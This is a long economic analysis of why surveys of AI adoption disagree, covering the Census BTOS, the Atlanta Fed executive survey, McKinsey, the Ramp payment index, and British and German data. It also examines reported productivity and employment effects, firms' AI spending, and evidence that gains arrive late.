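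AI agents widen the gap further, since the workers' surveys count only time spent "actively using" AI, not the hours an agent works unattended. Some use also goes unnoticed. Bick and colleagues treat their estimates of use as a lower bound because respondents may not think of automatic writing suggestions, for example, as generative AI.

Time saved is a partial check on how much this matters. If many workers had started handing whole jobs to agents, the hours they saved should have grown faster than the hours they spent using AI. In the RPS, that hadn't happened by August 2026. Workers saved about 0.39 hours for each hour of use at the start of the series, 0.35 in May 2026 and 0.40 in August. In computing occupations, where coding agents are presumably most common, active use rose from 9.7% of work hours in late 2025 to 15.1% in spring 2026, so any time agents saved on supervision didn't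 reduce total active use. The time-saved figures depend on workers' guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI, and a worker who uses an agent for something they wouldn't otherwise have attempted may report no saving.

Counting AI uses from software logs avoids relying on anyone's memory, but it gives a request to fix one sentence the same weight as a request to draft a whole report. *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace* (Counts, 2026) used logs from Microsoft's office software at several large international companies. People who used the AI system more than 100 times in 20 weeks went on to perform 21.2% more actions such as creating content in Word. A hundred uses in 20 weeks is only five a week, which might take ten minutes in all.

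People can remember how often they use AI more easily than how many hours they spend using it, and frequency of use was growing quickly. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports polling by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos in which the share of US adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Over the last three of those months, the share of work hours spent using AI fell in the RPS. Both results can be right, because the poll includes use at home and people without jobs, and because someone who asks a chatbot one question every day counts as a near-daily user but spends only a few minutes a week on it.

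## Why other surveys report lower or higher adoption

In the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), about 18% of US firms reported using AI at the end of 2025, compared with 78% in the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), the US part of the executive survey. In April 2026, Allen compared both figures with the 41% of individuals who used generative AI for work. All three figures are for the same economy and date from within a few weeks of each other.

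BTOS is a much larger business survey than the SBU. The Census Bureau splits a sample of 1.2 million businesses into six groups and sends the questionnaire to one group every two weeks, so each firm receives it every 12 weeks for a year. In late 2025 about 20,000 firms answered each round, while 1,032 answered the SBU's AI questions.

### Weighting explains about a quarter of the gap

The 18% figure counts every firm equally, while the 78% figure weights firms by employment. Bonney and colleagues calculated the BTOS rate both ways for November 2025 to January 2026, and it rose from 18% to 32% when weighted by employment. Weighting both surveys by employment therefore cuts the gap from 60 percentage points to 46.

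The SBU figure can also be calculated in a way closer to the BTOS method, by counting every firm in the sample once. Allen notes that this gives an adoption rate of 69.4%. That still isn't an estimate for all US firms, because the SBU deliberately includes many large ones. The table shows the mix of firm sizes in each survey. Its last column gives BTOS adoption rates from Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged over the six survey rounds to early October 2026.

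| Employees | Share of US firms | Share of US employment | Share of BTOS responses | Share of SBU responses | BTOS adoption, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 89.6% | 38.2% | about 22.6% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 5.1% | 14.9% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 3.2% | 19.5% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 2.2% | 27.4% | 40.7% |

We can roughly estimate what the SBU would show if its sample had the same mix of firm sizes as the US. Allen reports that the two smallest size groups in the SBU had similar adoption rates. If so, and if the SBU's weights match national employment, the 69.4% and 78% figures imply that around 60% of its firms with fewer than 50 employees used AI. Nearly all US firms are that small, so the national figure would also be around 60%. Weighting would then account for about 18 points of the gap, compared with 14 by Bonney and colleagues'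 method.

Allen thought differences in samples and units of analysis were probably the biggest reason the surveys disagree. They may still be, but they leave more than 40 percentage points of the gap unexplained.

John Haltiwanger, one of Bonney's co-authors, gives weighting a larger role. In an interview published by the Richmond Fed, *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026), he points out that the figure of almost 80% is employment-weighted and comes from about 1,000 of the country's six million firms. In the Census data, adoption is 50% to 70% among larger firms in the sectors that use AI most. He considers this consistent with the executive surveys, whose mix of firm sizes and industries he describes as very similar.

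The table above doesn't support that explanation. Applying the BTOS adoption rates to the SBU's mix of firm sizes gives about 30%, far below 69.4%, even though the BTOS rates come from almost a year later. Industry doesn't explain the gap either. The SBU sample closely matches the US economy by industry and includes many builders and restaurants, so its 78% should be compared with the 32% for all sectors. Haltiwanger is right that a measure of any use, weighted by employment, gives a high figure, but the same measure calculated from Census data is still less than half as high.

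### The change of question in November 2025

Until 17 November 2025, the Census Bureau's BTOS asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. A hotel that used a chatbot only to write its adverts could truthfully answer no. The Bureau then widened the question to cover use "in any of its business functions".

According to Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, 10% of businesses used AI by the old definition in September 2025 and 17.3% by the new one in November. Very little of that increase can be real growth. The rate under the old definition had risen by 3.9 points in the year to September, or about a third of a point a month, so two more months at that pace would have added less than one point.

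Changing the question had the largest proportional effect in industries that make physical things. Allen's figures imply that the rate rose from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing and from about 23% to 33% in professional services. The old question would miss a furniture maker that used AI for its catalogue and invoices but not to make furniture. It already covered much of a law firm's AI use, because the firm's documents are its product.

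The old, narrower wording does not explain any of the 60-point gap, because the 18% comes from the wider question. It does distort older comparisons. In the first version of their paper, Yotzov and colleagues wrote that adoption was almost ten times as high in a McKinsey survey (88%) as in BTOS (about 9%). But the 9% was an employment-weighted figure from February 2024, under the narrow question, while the 88% was for 2025. McKinsey's figure is less than three times the 32% that BTOS showed under the wider question.

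Adoption in BTOS has kept rising under the new wording, reaching 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page of Census data from the consultancy Kent Applied. The first part of this rise was close to what firms had predicted. In a Bureau of Economic Analysis study reported by TechInformed, just over 20% of businesses in late 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% used it in the second quarter of 2026.

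The series now has another break, starting on 19 October 2026. Willison found that from that date the question asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The Census Bureau made the change because of an executive order. Willison wonders whether the new name will affect the answers, but the new examples could matter just as much. The old ones were technical terms such as "machine learning" and "natural language processing", while the new ones include marketing, coding, customer service and price-setting, which a shop owner is much more likely to recognise.

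### How far AI reaches inside firms

From November 2025 to February 2026, the Census Bureau added questions to BTOS about which business functions firms used AI in, information that the executive survey lacks. The questions covered 15 functions, from finance and human resources to research and development (Grundy and Breaux 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). About 117,000 businesses responded, roughly 10% of those asked.

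Bonney and colleagues report that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52% of adopters), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Since adopters were 18% of firms, about 9% of all US firms used AI for sales and marketing. Distribution, production and sourcing were among the least common functions, which helps to explain why the old question about producing goods and services failed to capture so much AI use.

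The supplement had separate questions about workers' tasks. Workers used AI for their tasks at 23% of firms, or 41% weighted by employment. Bonney and colleagues found that 85% of these firms used it for writing or editing, 50% for searching for information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents. Use was again narrow, with 65% of these firms limiting it to three or fewer tasks. Two thirds of users had AI only assist with existing tasks, not replace them or create new ones.

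Use by workers was therefore more common than use by the business. Some respondents evidently knew that colleagues used AI but didn't count this as use by the firm. Haltiwanger suggests that people at these firms use AI for tasks such as emails without being required to. Other firms used AI in a business function but not in workers' tasks, as a retailer might if an automated system set its prices.

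### From 18% to 78% in four steps

The workers' figure makes it possible to divide the gap between BTOS and the SBU into smaller pieces.

| Measure | Share | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| BTOS: the business uses AI, every firm counted once | 18% | |
| BTOS: the business uses AI, weighted by employment | 32% | 14 |
| BTOS: workers use AI for their tasks, weighted by employment | 41% | 9 |
| SBU: the business generates text with LLMs, weighted by employment | 54% | 13 |
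| SBU: the business uses any listed AI technology, weighted by employment | 78% | 24 |

Weighting adds 14 percentage points, and asking about workers' use of AI adds at least nine more. Some firms use AI in a business function even though their workers don't use it, so a BTOS measure that counted either kind of use would be above 41%.

The last step, 24 points, comes from executives who ticked a technology other than text generation on the SBU's list. Their firms might include a factory with AI inspection cameras or a shop whose designer makes pictures with AI. BTOS should include such firms too, because its question mentioned machine learning, but it had no list of technologies to remind respondents. Nobody has tested how much a list adds by giving the same respondents both versions, so 24 points is the most that the wider range of technologies could explain.

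The closest like-for-like comparison is between workers' use of AI in BTOS (41%) and text generation in the SBU (54%), a gap of 13 points. The match isn't exact, since workers might use AI for pictures and executives might count text that a system generates without any worker's involvement. Still, with roughly the same question and the same kind of weights, the gap is much smaller than the one between 18% and 78%.

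The time period could explain a few points of the remaining gap. The main BTOS question covers the last two weeks, while the SBU's covers what a firm "currently" uses. In the survey of individuals that Allen uses, 40.7% used generative AI for work, but only 35.2% had done so in the previous week. The effect should be smaller for firms, because a firm that uses AI is missed only if nobody there uses it for two weeks, which is much more likely at a three-person plumbing company than at a bank.

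Allen also suggests that respondents may still read the BTOS question as asking about significant use of AI, which the Census Bureau originally designed it to capture. This effect is hard to measure, but an office manager who has answered "no" three times because the firm only dabbles in AI may answer "no" again despite the new wording.

### Who answers, and who takes part

Yotzov and colleagues have a different explanation for the low BTOS figures. They write that BTOS respondents are typically not executives and so may not know whether their firm uses AI.

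Allen doubts that this is the main cause, because respondents who aren't sure can answer "do not know", and only 10% or 11% did so in late 2025. Those answers are included in the total used to calculate BTOS percentages. If the firms that gave them used AI at the same rate as the others, the true rate would be about 20% instead of 18%. If all of them used AI, it would be at most 29%.

But Allen's argument covers only people who realize they don't know whether their firm uses AI. A bookkeeper who has never seen anyone use AI may confidently answer "no" even though the sales team uses it every day.

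BTOS respondents seem to miss much of their colleagues' AI use. In BTOS, 41% of employees work at a firm where someone uses AI for their tasks. In the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of individuals, 41% of workers use generative AI for their own jobs. Both figures can be right only if everyone at the firms BTOS counts as using AI uses it and no one at any other firm does. BTOS leaves out government and the self-employed, but that is unlikely to explain the discrepancy. The other possibility is that too many people in the online survey say they use AI.

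The authors are probably right that BTOS respondents miss some AI use, but the executives in their own survey seem to miss some too. If only the 54% of employees at firms with LLM text generation could use generative AI, about three quarters of them would have to use it to reach 41% of all workers. That seems high, given how many people work in warehouses, kitchens and hospital wards. The 78% is easier to reconcile with the 41%, because only about half of the employees at AI-using firms would have to use generative AI.

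Differences in who agrees to take part could also affect the adoption figures. BTOS is voluntary, like the executive panels, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*. About nine in ten firms do not respond to BTOS, so its large sample does not protect it against bias. If firms that use AI are also more willing to answer online questionnaires, both surveys overstate adoption, possibly by different amounts.

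Selection alone could plausibly produce the 13-point step, because AI-using firms would only have to be about 1.7 times as likely as other firms to be in the SBU panel. To produce the 37-point gap between 41% and 78%, they would have to be five times as likely, which is hard to believe because the panel's questions are mostly about sales and staffing.

Respondents may also shape their answers to make a good impression, and Allen thinks the direction of this effect has changed. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, companies worried about security and had a reason to keep quiet about AI, but senior leaders may now want to show that they are making their firms more efficient.

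Together, weighting and the question about workers account for at least 23 of the 60 points. The SBU's longer list of technologies might account for up to 24 more. Other causes account for the remaining 13 to 37 points, but the existing data aren't sufficient to separate their effects.

### McKinsey's nine in ten

Some estimates are higher than the SBU's. In the 2026 McKinsey survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, reports that 1,719 people in 97 countries answered the survey between 4 May and 8 June. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's contribution to world GDP.

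Those weights adjust for the size of economies, not of firms, and about 36% of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. In the United States, less than 1% of firms have 250 or more employees, and most of those have revenue far below $1 billion. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the average business from McKinsey's figure.

The adoption figure in McKinsey's 2025 survey looks high even for large organisations. Among very large US firms in information, professional services and finance, the sectors that use AI most, employment-weighted adoption in BTOS was only 60% to 70% in the winter of 2025–26. A few months of growth would narrow the difference. Yotzov and colleagues also describe McKinsey's survey as a paid internet survey in which it is unclear whether the respondents are really executives.

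The 2025 result was 88%, so the headline figure has barely changed in a year. Few non-users remain in the sample, so the figure can't rise much further and is a poor measure of growth.

### Payments instead of answers

The Ramp AI Index avoids most of the problems with survey respondents because it uses payment records instead. Ramp, a US company that provides corporate cards and payment software, checks which of its customers paid for an AI product or service in a given month. In September 2026, 55.9% did, according to Benaich. The index covers more than 85,000 US businesses.

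The index tracks payments, so no one has to decide what counts as "using AI". But it misses free chatbots, so an accountancy firm whose staff use only free versions isn't counted as an adopter. It also misses AI features that come with ordinary office software and anything a firm buys through another card or bank. On the other hand, it counts unused subscriptions, so a firm that pays $20 a month for a forgotten chatbot account is recorded as an adopter.

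A bigger problem is that the sample consists of Ramp's customers. The summary of the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) overstates the figure's reach by describing it as covering "more than half of all businesses". Firms that manage their spending with new financial software are probably quicker than typical firms to buy AI. BTOS put adoption at 24.6% at almost the same time, less than half of Ramp's figure, even though it also counts firms that use AI without paying for it. Either Ramp's customers are very different from other businesses or BTOS misses many users, and probably both.

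### Britain and Germany

British surveys differ in much the same way as American ones. The Office for National Statistics put adoption among businesses with ten or more employees at 35% in mid-2026, about half the 71% in the Bank of England's panel the previous winter. Weighting all firms in the panel equally would narrow that gap by only four or five percentage points.

Surveys of company leaders don't always find such high adoption. Yotzov and colleagues report that the Institute of Directors, a British association of company directors, put adoption at around 49% in 2025. Adoption in the Bank of England's panel had already reached 61% that spring. They also cite a 2024 survey by the London School of Economics and the Confederation of British Industry, a business lobby group, in which 25% of firms had made specific investments in AI. That is a much stricter test, because a firm can use a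 free chatbot without investing in anything.

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) offers a partial check on the Bundesbank's 65% figure for Germany. It uses a postal survey of chief executives from mid-2026, in which 67.3% of respondents used AI daily or several times a week. The average firm used 2.2 of the six kinds of AI application listed. Frequent use is a stricter measure than any use, so this result makes the Bundesbank's figure look reasonable. However, the postal survey over-represents large firms and took place about six months later. It is also another survey of executives, so it would share any tendency they have to overstate AI use.

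### Which figure answers which question

Allen recommends using BTOS for the share of US businesses that have adopted AI, using the survey of individuals for the share of workers who use generative AI, and treating the SBU as an upper bound on how many people have access to AI tools at work.

The first recommendation is sound as long as readers treat the BTOS rate as probably too low. No other US source here comes close to representing millions of small firms. The "upper bound" is less certain. Allen expects the SBU to overstate access because many employees at AI-using firms have no access to the tools. But the SBU also leaves out employees who use free chatbots at work when their firm reports no AI use.

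| Question | Figure to use |
|---|---|
| What share of US businesses use AI? | BTOS: 18% in winter 2025–26 and 24.6% in early October 2026, both probably too low |
| What share of US employees work at a firm whose executive reports using AI? | SBU: 78% in November 2025 |
| What share of US workers use generative AI for their own jobs? | Real-Time Population Survey: about 41% in November 2025 |
| How widely do US adopters use AI within the business? | Bonney and colleagues: 57% use it in three or fewer of 15 functions |
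| What share of Ramp's US customers pay for AI? | Ramp AI Index: 55.9% in September 2026 |
| Is AI in regular use somewhere in most large organisations? | McKinsey: yes, at nearly nine in ten of the organisations in its 2026 sample, which leans towards large ones |

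## Spending on AI, and whether light use explains the small reported effects

In the executive survey, Yotzov and colleagues asked how AI had affected firms' employment and productivity, measured as volume of sales per employee, over the past three years. More than 90% of executives reported no effect on employment, and 89% reported none on productivity. These results made the news in February 2026.

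| Country | No effect on employment | Average effect on employment | No effect on productivity | Average effect on productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 89% | −0.09% | 91% | +0.24% |
| United Kingdom | 89% | −0.14% | 89% | +0.29% |
| Germany | 95% | +0.07% | 91% | +0.24% |
| Australia | 81% | +0.32% | 79% | +0.49% |
| **All four** | **over 90%** | **0.00%** | **89%** | **+0.29%** |

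Executives chose from five answers, ranging from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%. The researchers counted small effects as 2.5%, large ones as 7.5% and "no impact" as zero, so these averages are as approximate as the 1.5-hour figure.

The nine in ten firms that saw no effect include the 31% that used no AI. If none of them reported an effect, about 16% of AI users saw their productivity change (11 ÷ 69). The average gain of 0.29% across all firms comes from the 11% that saw a change, whose gains averaged about 2.6% (0.29 ÷ 0.11).

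News reports often put this result next to the hours that executives themselves spend using AI. Rogelberg (2026), in *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity*, gives the 1.5 hours in one sentence and the nearly 90% of firms that reported no effect in the next. Readers could easily conclude that AI had done little because people hardly used it.

### The argument from light use

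There is good evidence that most use is light. Carollo and colleagues found that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, and Bick and colleagues found that in most occupations, fewer than half of workers use generative AI.

According to figures Nordqvist reports for May 2026, American workers saved about 21 minutes for each hour they used generative AI. At that rate, if everyone at a firm used AI for 1.5 hours in a 40-hour week, each person would save about 31 minutes, or 1.3% of the week. Even if the firm turned all of that time into extra sales, an executive would struggle to tell a 1.3% gain from an ordinary change in demand.

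The firm might not gain even that much, because 31 minutes a week is only about six minutes a day. A clerk at a letting agency who spends six fewer minutes a day on emails won't let more flats as a result, and an agency with eight clerks can't cut the number of clerks by 1.3%.

But 1.3% is more than four times the 0.29% that executives reported. The gap is wider in the United States, where workers estimated that AI saved them 2.0% of their work hours in autumn 2025, while executives reported a productivity gain of 0.24%. Light use can explain why gains weren't 10%, but it can't explain this gap. Either workers overestimate the savings or most of the saved time doesn't lead to more sales.

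Some company advisers favour the second explanation. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, quotes Brian Elliott of Charter, who says that individuals report productivity gains while their companies see hardly any results. According to Elliott, AI has sped up writing code but not working out what to do with it.

### Executives' hours are a weak test

Yotzov and colleagues use executives' hours as a proxy for their firms' AI use because executives can tell their staff to use AI. But a finance director who never uses a chatbot can still tell a call centre of 300 people to use one all day. Larger British firms were more likely to use AI, although their executives spent slightly less time using it.

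Differences between countries don't support the argument either. American executives used AI the most, at 1.7 hours a week, and their firms had the highest adoption rate, but they reported the same productivity gain as German executives, who averaged 1.4 hours. Australia had the lowest adoption rate and the largest reported gain.

Four countries are too few to settle the question, and the Australian figures are the least certain. Still, if light use by executives were the main reason for the small effects, the reported effects should differ at least somewhat between the United States and Germany.

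### What firms spend

Spending is a better measure of a firm's commitment to AI because it covers the whole business. In March 2026 the Atlanta Fed asked the US executives on its panel how much their firms had spent on AI in 2025 and expected to spend in 2026, including software, subscriptions, hardware, training and IT support. Barrero and colleagues report an average of $1,358 per employee for 2025 and $2,068 for 2026, a rise of about 50%.

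Most firms spend far less than the average. More than half expected to spend $200 or less per employee in 2026, while the top tenth expected to spend at least $2,800. For example, if nine of ten equally sized firms spent $200 per employee and the tenth spent $18,880, the average would be $2,068, although no firm spent close to that.

Weighting adds to the gap because Barrero and colleagues found the largest investments at larger firms. The $2,068 figure is weighted by number of employees, while "more than half" is an unweighted share of firms.

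The average also depends on how the researchers treated extreme answers. They replaced any figure above the 99th percentile with the value at that percentile, so that a few very large budgets wouldn't dominate the average. Without this cap, the 2026 average would be $3,108. The researchers multiplied the capped average by the number of private-sector employees to estimate total spending of $280 billion. The uncapped average would give about $420 billion.

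Two hundred dollars per employee per year is about $17 a month, less than a $20 monthly chatbot subscription. If an employee costs the firm $80,000 a year, that is 0.25% of the total. It would be surprising if so little spending had changed sales per employee by much.

Spending also differs by industry. Professional and business services firms expected to spend $3,470 per employee in 2026, compared with nearly $900 in manufacturing.

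A separate survey of 734 US financial executives found similarly low spending at typical firms. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) report median planned spending for 2026 of $357 per employee at firms with fewer than 500 employees and $258 at larger ones. Subscriptions, services and training made up 65% of AI spending at the smaller firms and 54% at the larger ones. The March version of the paper gives a median total planned budget of $35,000, far below the mean of $8.3 million.

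In the summer 2026 wave, US firms expected to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI, and 2% of firms accounted for more than half of all AI spending. How striking that concentration is depends on whether the 2% refers to all US firms or to the firms in the panel. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms but have 56% of the employees, so they would account for more than half of the spending even if every firm spent the same amount per employee. The result is much more striking if it describes the panel, where over a quarter of firms are that large. The gap between $200 and $2,800 per employee is clearer evidence of uneven use because it adjusts for the number of employees.

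Spending therefore supports the argument from light use better than executives' hours do. The typical firm has bought little AI, so it has seen little effect from it. Nobody has shown that the 9% of US executives who reported an effect on productivity work at the firms in the top tenth of spending, and the two figures come from different months and use different weights.

Some heavy spenders also report little benefit. Peck describes an executive who inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the spending had achieved. She also cites Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, whose data show flat revenue per worker and profit margins at S&P 500 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. Revenue per worker might have fallen without AI, so these data can't isolate its effect, but they show no sign that large AI budgets have quickly produced gains.

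### Adoption and gains in British industries

If more use leads to larger effects, industries with higher adoption should report larger gains. The British results allow a rough comparison.

| UK industry | Firms using AI | Reported productivity gain over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Professional and scientific services | 87% | 0.5% |
| Finance and insurance | 86% | 0.3% |
| Information and communications | 83% | 0.8% |
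| Transport and storage | 73% | 0.2% |
| Real estate | 72% | 0.1% |
| Wholesale and retail | 71% | 0.1% |
| Administrative and support services | 70% | 0.2% |
| Manufacturing | 69% | 0.5% |
| Health | 66% | 0.2% |
| Recreational services | 66% | 0.2% |
| Other services | 66% | 0.2% |
| Construction | 63% | 0.0% |
| Other production | 63% | 0.0% |
| Accommodation and food | 58% | 0.4% |

The two columns are loosely correlated, at about 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the points lie on a straight upward line. Without the information and communications industry, the correlation drops to 0.39, which could easily be due to chance with 13 industries.

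The information and communications industry has high adoption and the largest gain. It includes software companies, whose staff probably use AI much more than most people do, so it is the survey's best evidence that heavy use brings larger gains.

Accommodation and food has the lowest AI adoption but an above-average gain in sales per employee. If only firms that use AI gained, their average gain would be about 0.7% in accommodation and food and 0.35% among banks and insurers. Accommodation and food firms also reported that AI had cut employment by 0.4%, one of the largest falls in any industry, so their sales per employee may have risen because they had fewer employees, not because they sold more.

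These figures are too imprecise to support much more than that. With about 140 firms in an average industry, the margin of error for the gain is probably at least 0.2 points either way, so the true gain in hotels might be average. Adoption also measures only whether firms use AI, and the argument is about how much they use it.

A better test would compare firms with each other, for example the average productivity gain at firms using one technology with the gain at firms using four. Yotzov and colleagues had the data to do this, because the same executives reported which technologies their firms used, how many hours they used AI and what effect it had had, but the tables for the first wave contain no such comparison. The regressions examine which firms use AI and which expect effects from it, not which have already seen effects. The closest result is that British firms whose productivity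 grew faster in 2025 were slightly more likely to use AI, which doesn't show whether AI caused the growth.

### Gains may arrive late

Computers are the usual precedent for a technology that spread before its benefits appeared. Rogelberg recounts that US productivity growth fell from 2.9% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.1% afterwards, even though businesses were buying computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth picked up between 1995 and 2005.

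On this view, firms can buy the technology easily, but they must also train people and reorganise work, which takes time before it earns anything. For example, a furniture maker might use AI to produce quotes in a minute but sell no more tables until its workshop can handle more orders.

The executives expected AI to have larger effects over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4%, about five times the gain they had seen so far, and cutting employment by 0.7%. American executives predicted a 2.25% rise in productivity over the same period. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Impact of AI on Productivity*, slides for a March 2026 talk, that this would roughly double US productivity growth. A 2.25% rise over three years adds 0.75 points a year, so it would double growth only if growth would otherwise be about 0.75% a year.

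Baslandze and colleagues offer more direct evidence of delay. They asked financial executives how much AI had changed output per worker, and separately how much it had changed revenue and employment. They used the last two answers to calculate an implied change in revenue per worker. The direct estimates in the table come from the March version of their paper, which had slightly more respondents.

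| AI's effect on productivity | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executives' direct estimate | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Executives thought AI had made workers 1.8% more productive in 2025, but only a third of that appeared in revenue per worker. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues suggest in *AI, productivity, and work* that revenue takes time to catch up and doesn't reflect some quality improvements. The implied gain expected for 2026 matches the direct estimate for 2025, which is consistent with a delay of about a year, although the 2026 figure is a forecast. The gap could also arise because executives overestimate productivity, which is hard to measure, and are more careful about revenue, which they can look up.

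These executives also reported an implied gain of 0.6% in one year, more than twice the 0.24% that American executives in the four-country survey reported for three years. Different scoring may explain part of the difference. Baslandze and colleagues counted effects above 10% as 15%, while Yotzov and colleagues counted everything above 5% as 7.5%. Both surveys found small, positive gains so far.

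Baslandze and colleagues also found that gains were most closely tied to developing products and reaching customers, and less to cutting costs. If that is right, what a firm uses AI for may matter as much as how many hours its staff use it.

National statistics don't show whether the delay is ending. Rogelberg reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated US productivity growth of 2.7% in 2025 and attributed it to firms starting to benefit from AI. But Carollo and colleagues conclude that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

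### Effects that executives might miss

Some executives may report no effect because the effect is too small to notice. About 58% of firms used AI but reported no change in productivity (69 minus 11). If each of them had gained half a per cent, the average gain would be 0.58% instead of 0.29%. The survey could therefore miss half of the total gain even if every executive answered carefully.

Effects on employment can also cancel out. In the summer 2026 wave, executives expected little net change in jobs over the next three years, but more than 40% expected AI to raise or lower employment at their own firm.

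US Census data show few effects on jobs over shorter periods. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 95.7% of businesses in the Census Bureau's survey saw no change in employment from AI over the previous six months, 2.3% saw an increase, and 2.0% saw a decrease. These percentages probably describe only businesses that use AI, because 5.4% reported a change in answer to the same questions two years earlier, when only about 5% of all businesses used AI.

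Employment records can reveal changes that managers don't notice or don't attribute to AI. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, combined Denmark's official survey of firms' technology use with a register of every wage payment in the country. They estimated each firm's employment trend in 2021 and 2022, then compared how far firms that first used AI in 2023 departed from their trends with how far similar non-users in the same industry departed from theirs.

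The two groups stayed close to their paths until 2023. After that, employment at the firms that had adopted AI fell behind employment at the non-users, by 6% after two years and 11% by late 2025. The whole gap came from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time employees, which fell about 15% behind. Firms hired fewer people instead of dismissing more. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment was about 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations.

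An executive could easily miss a change like this. Suppose a firm with 50 employees was on course to reach 60 but grew only to 51, 15% below that path. Since the firm still grew and nobody lost a job, the finance director might reasonably answer "no impact" when asked how AI had affected its number of employees.

Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the Danish slowdown, because a firm's decisions to adopt AI and to hire fewer people may come from the same plan. A small insurance broker that expects a difficult few years might do both. The Danish result also conflicts with the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, in which executives at large American firms expected AI to reduce their employment in 2026, while those at smaller firms expected a slight increase.

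Even if AI did cause the Danish slowdown, it would barely affect the results of a survey weighted by employment, because only 15% of the surveyed Danish firms used AI in 2023 and the ones that fell behind were small. Bonin and colleagues find the effect too small to show up in national employment. About half of the firms using AI said it had not yet been profitable, so a change in hiring can come before any financial return.

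### The summer 2026 estimate

In the summer 2026 wave, executives estimated that AI had raised productivity growth by 0.2% a year over the past three years. That adds up to about 0.6%, about twice the 0.29% in the winter wave. The comparison is rough because the new figure covers three more countries and is rounded, so the three-year gain could be anywhere from about 0.45% to 0.75%.

Executives' own AI use rose from about 1.5 to 2.1 hours a week between the two waves, and reported gains grew too, as the light-use explanation predicts. But gains that arrive late would also have grown over those months, even if AI use had not. The researchers could separate the two explanations by following firms whose AI use stayed the same between the waves. If those firms reported larger gains in the summer than in the winter, delay would be the better explanation.
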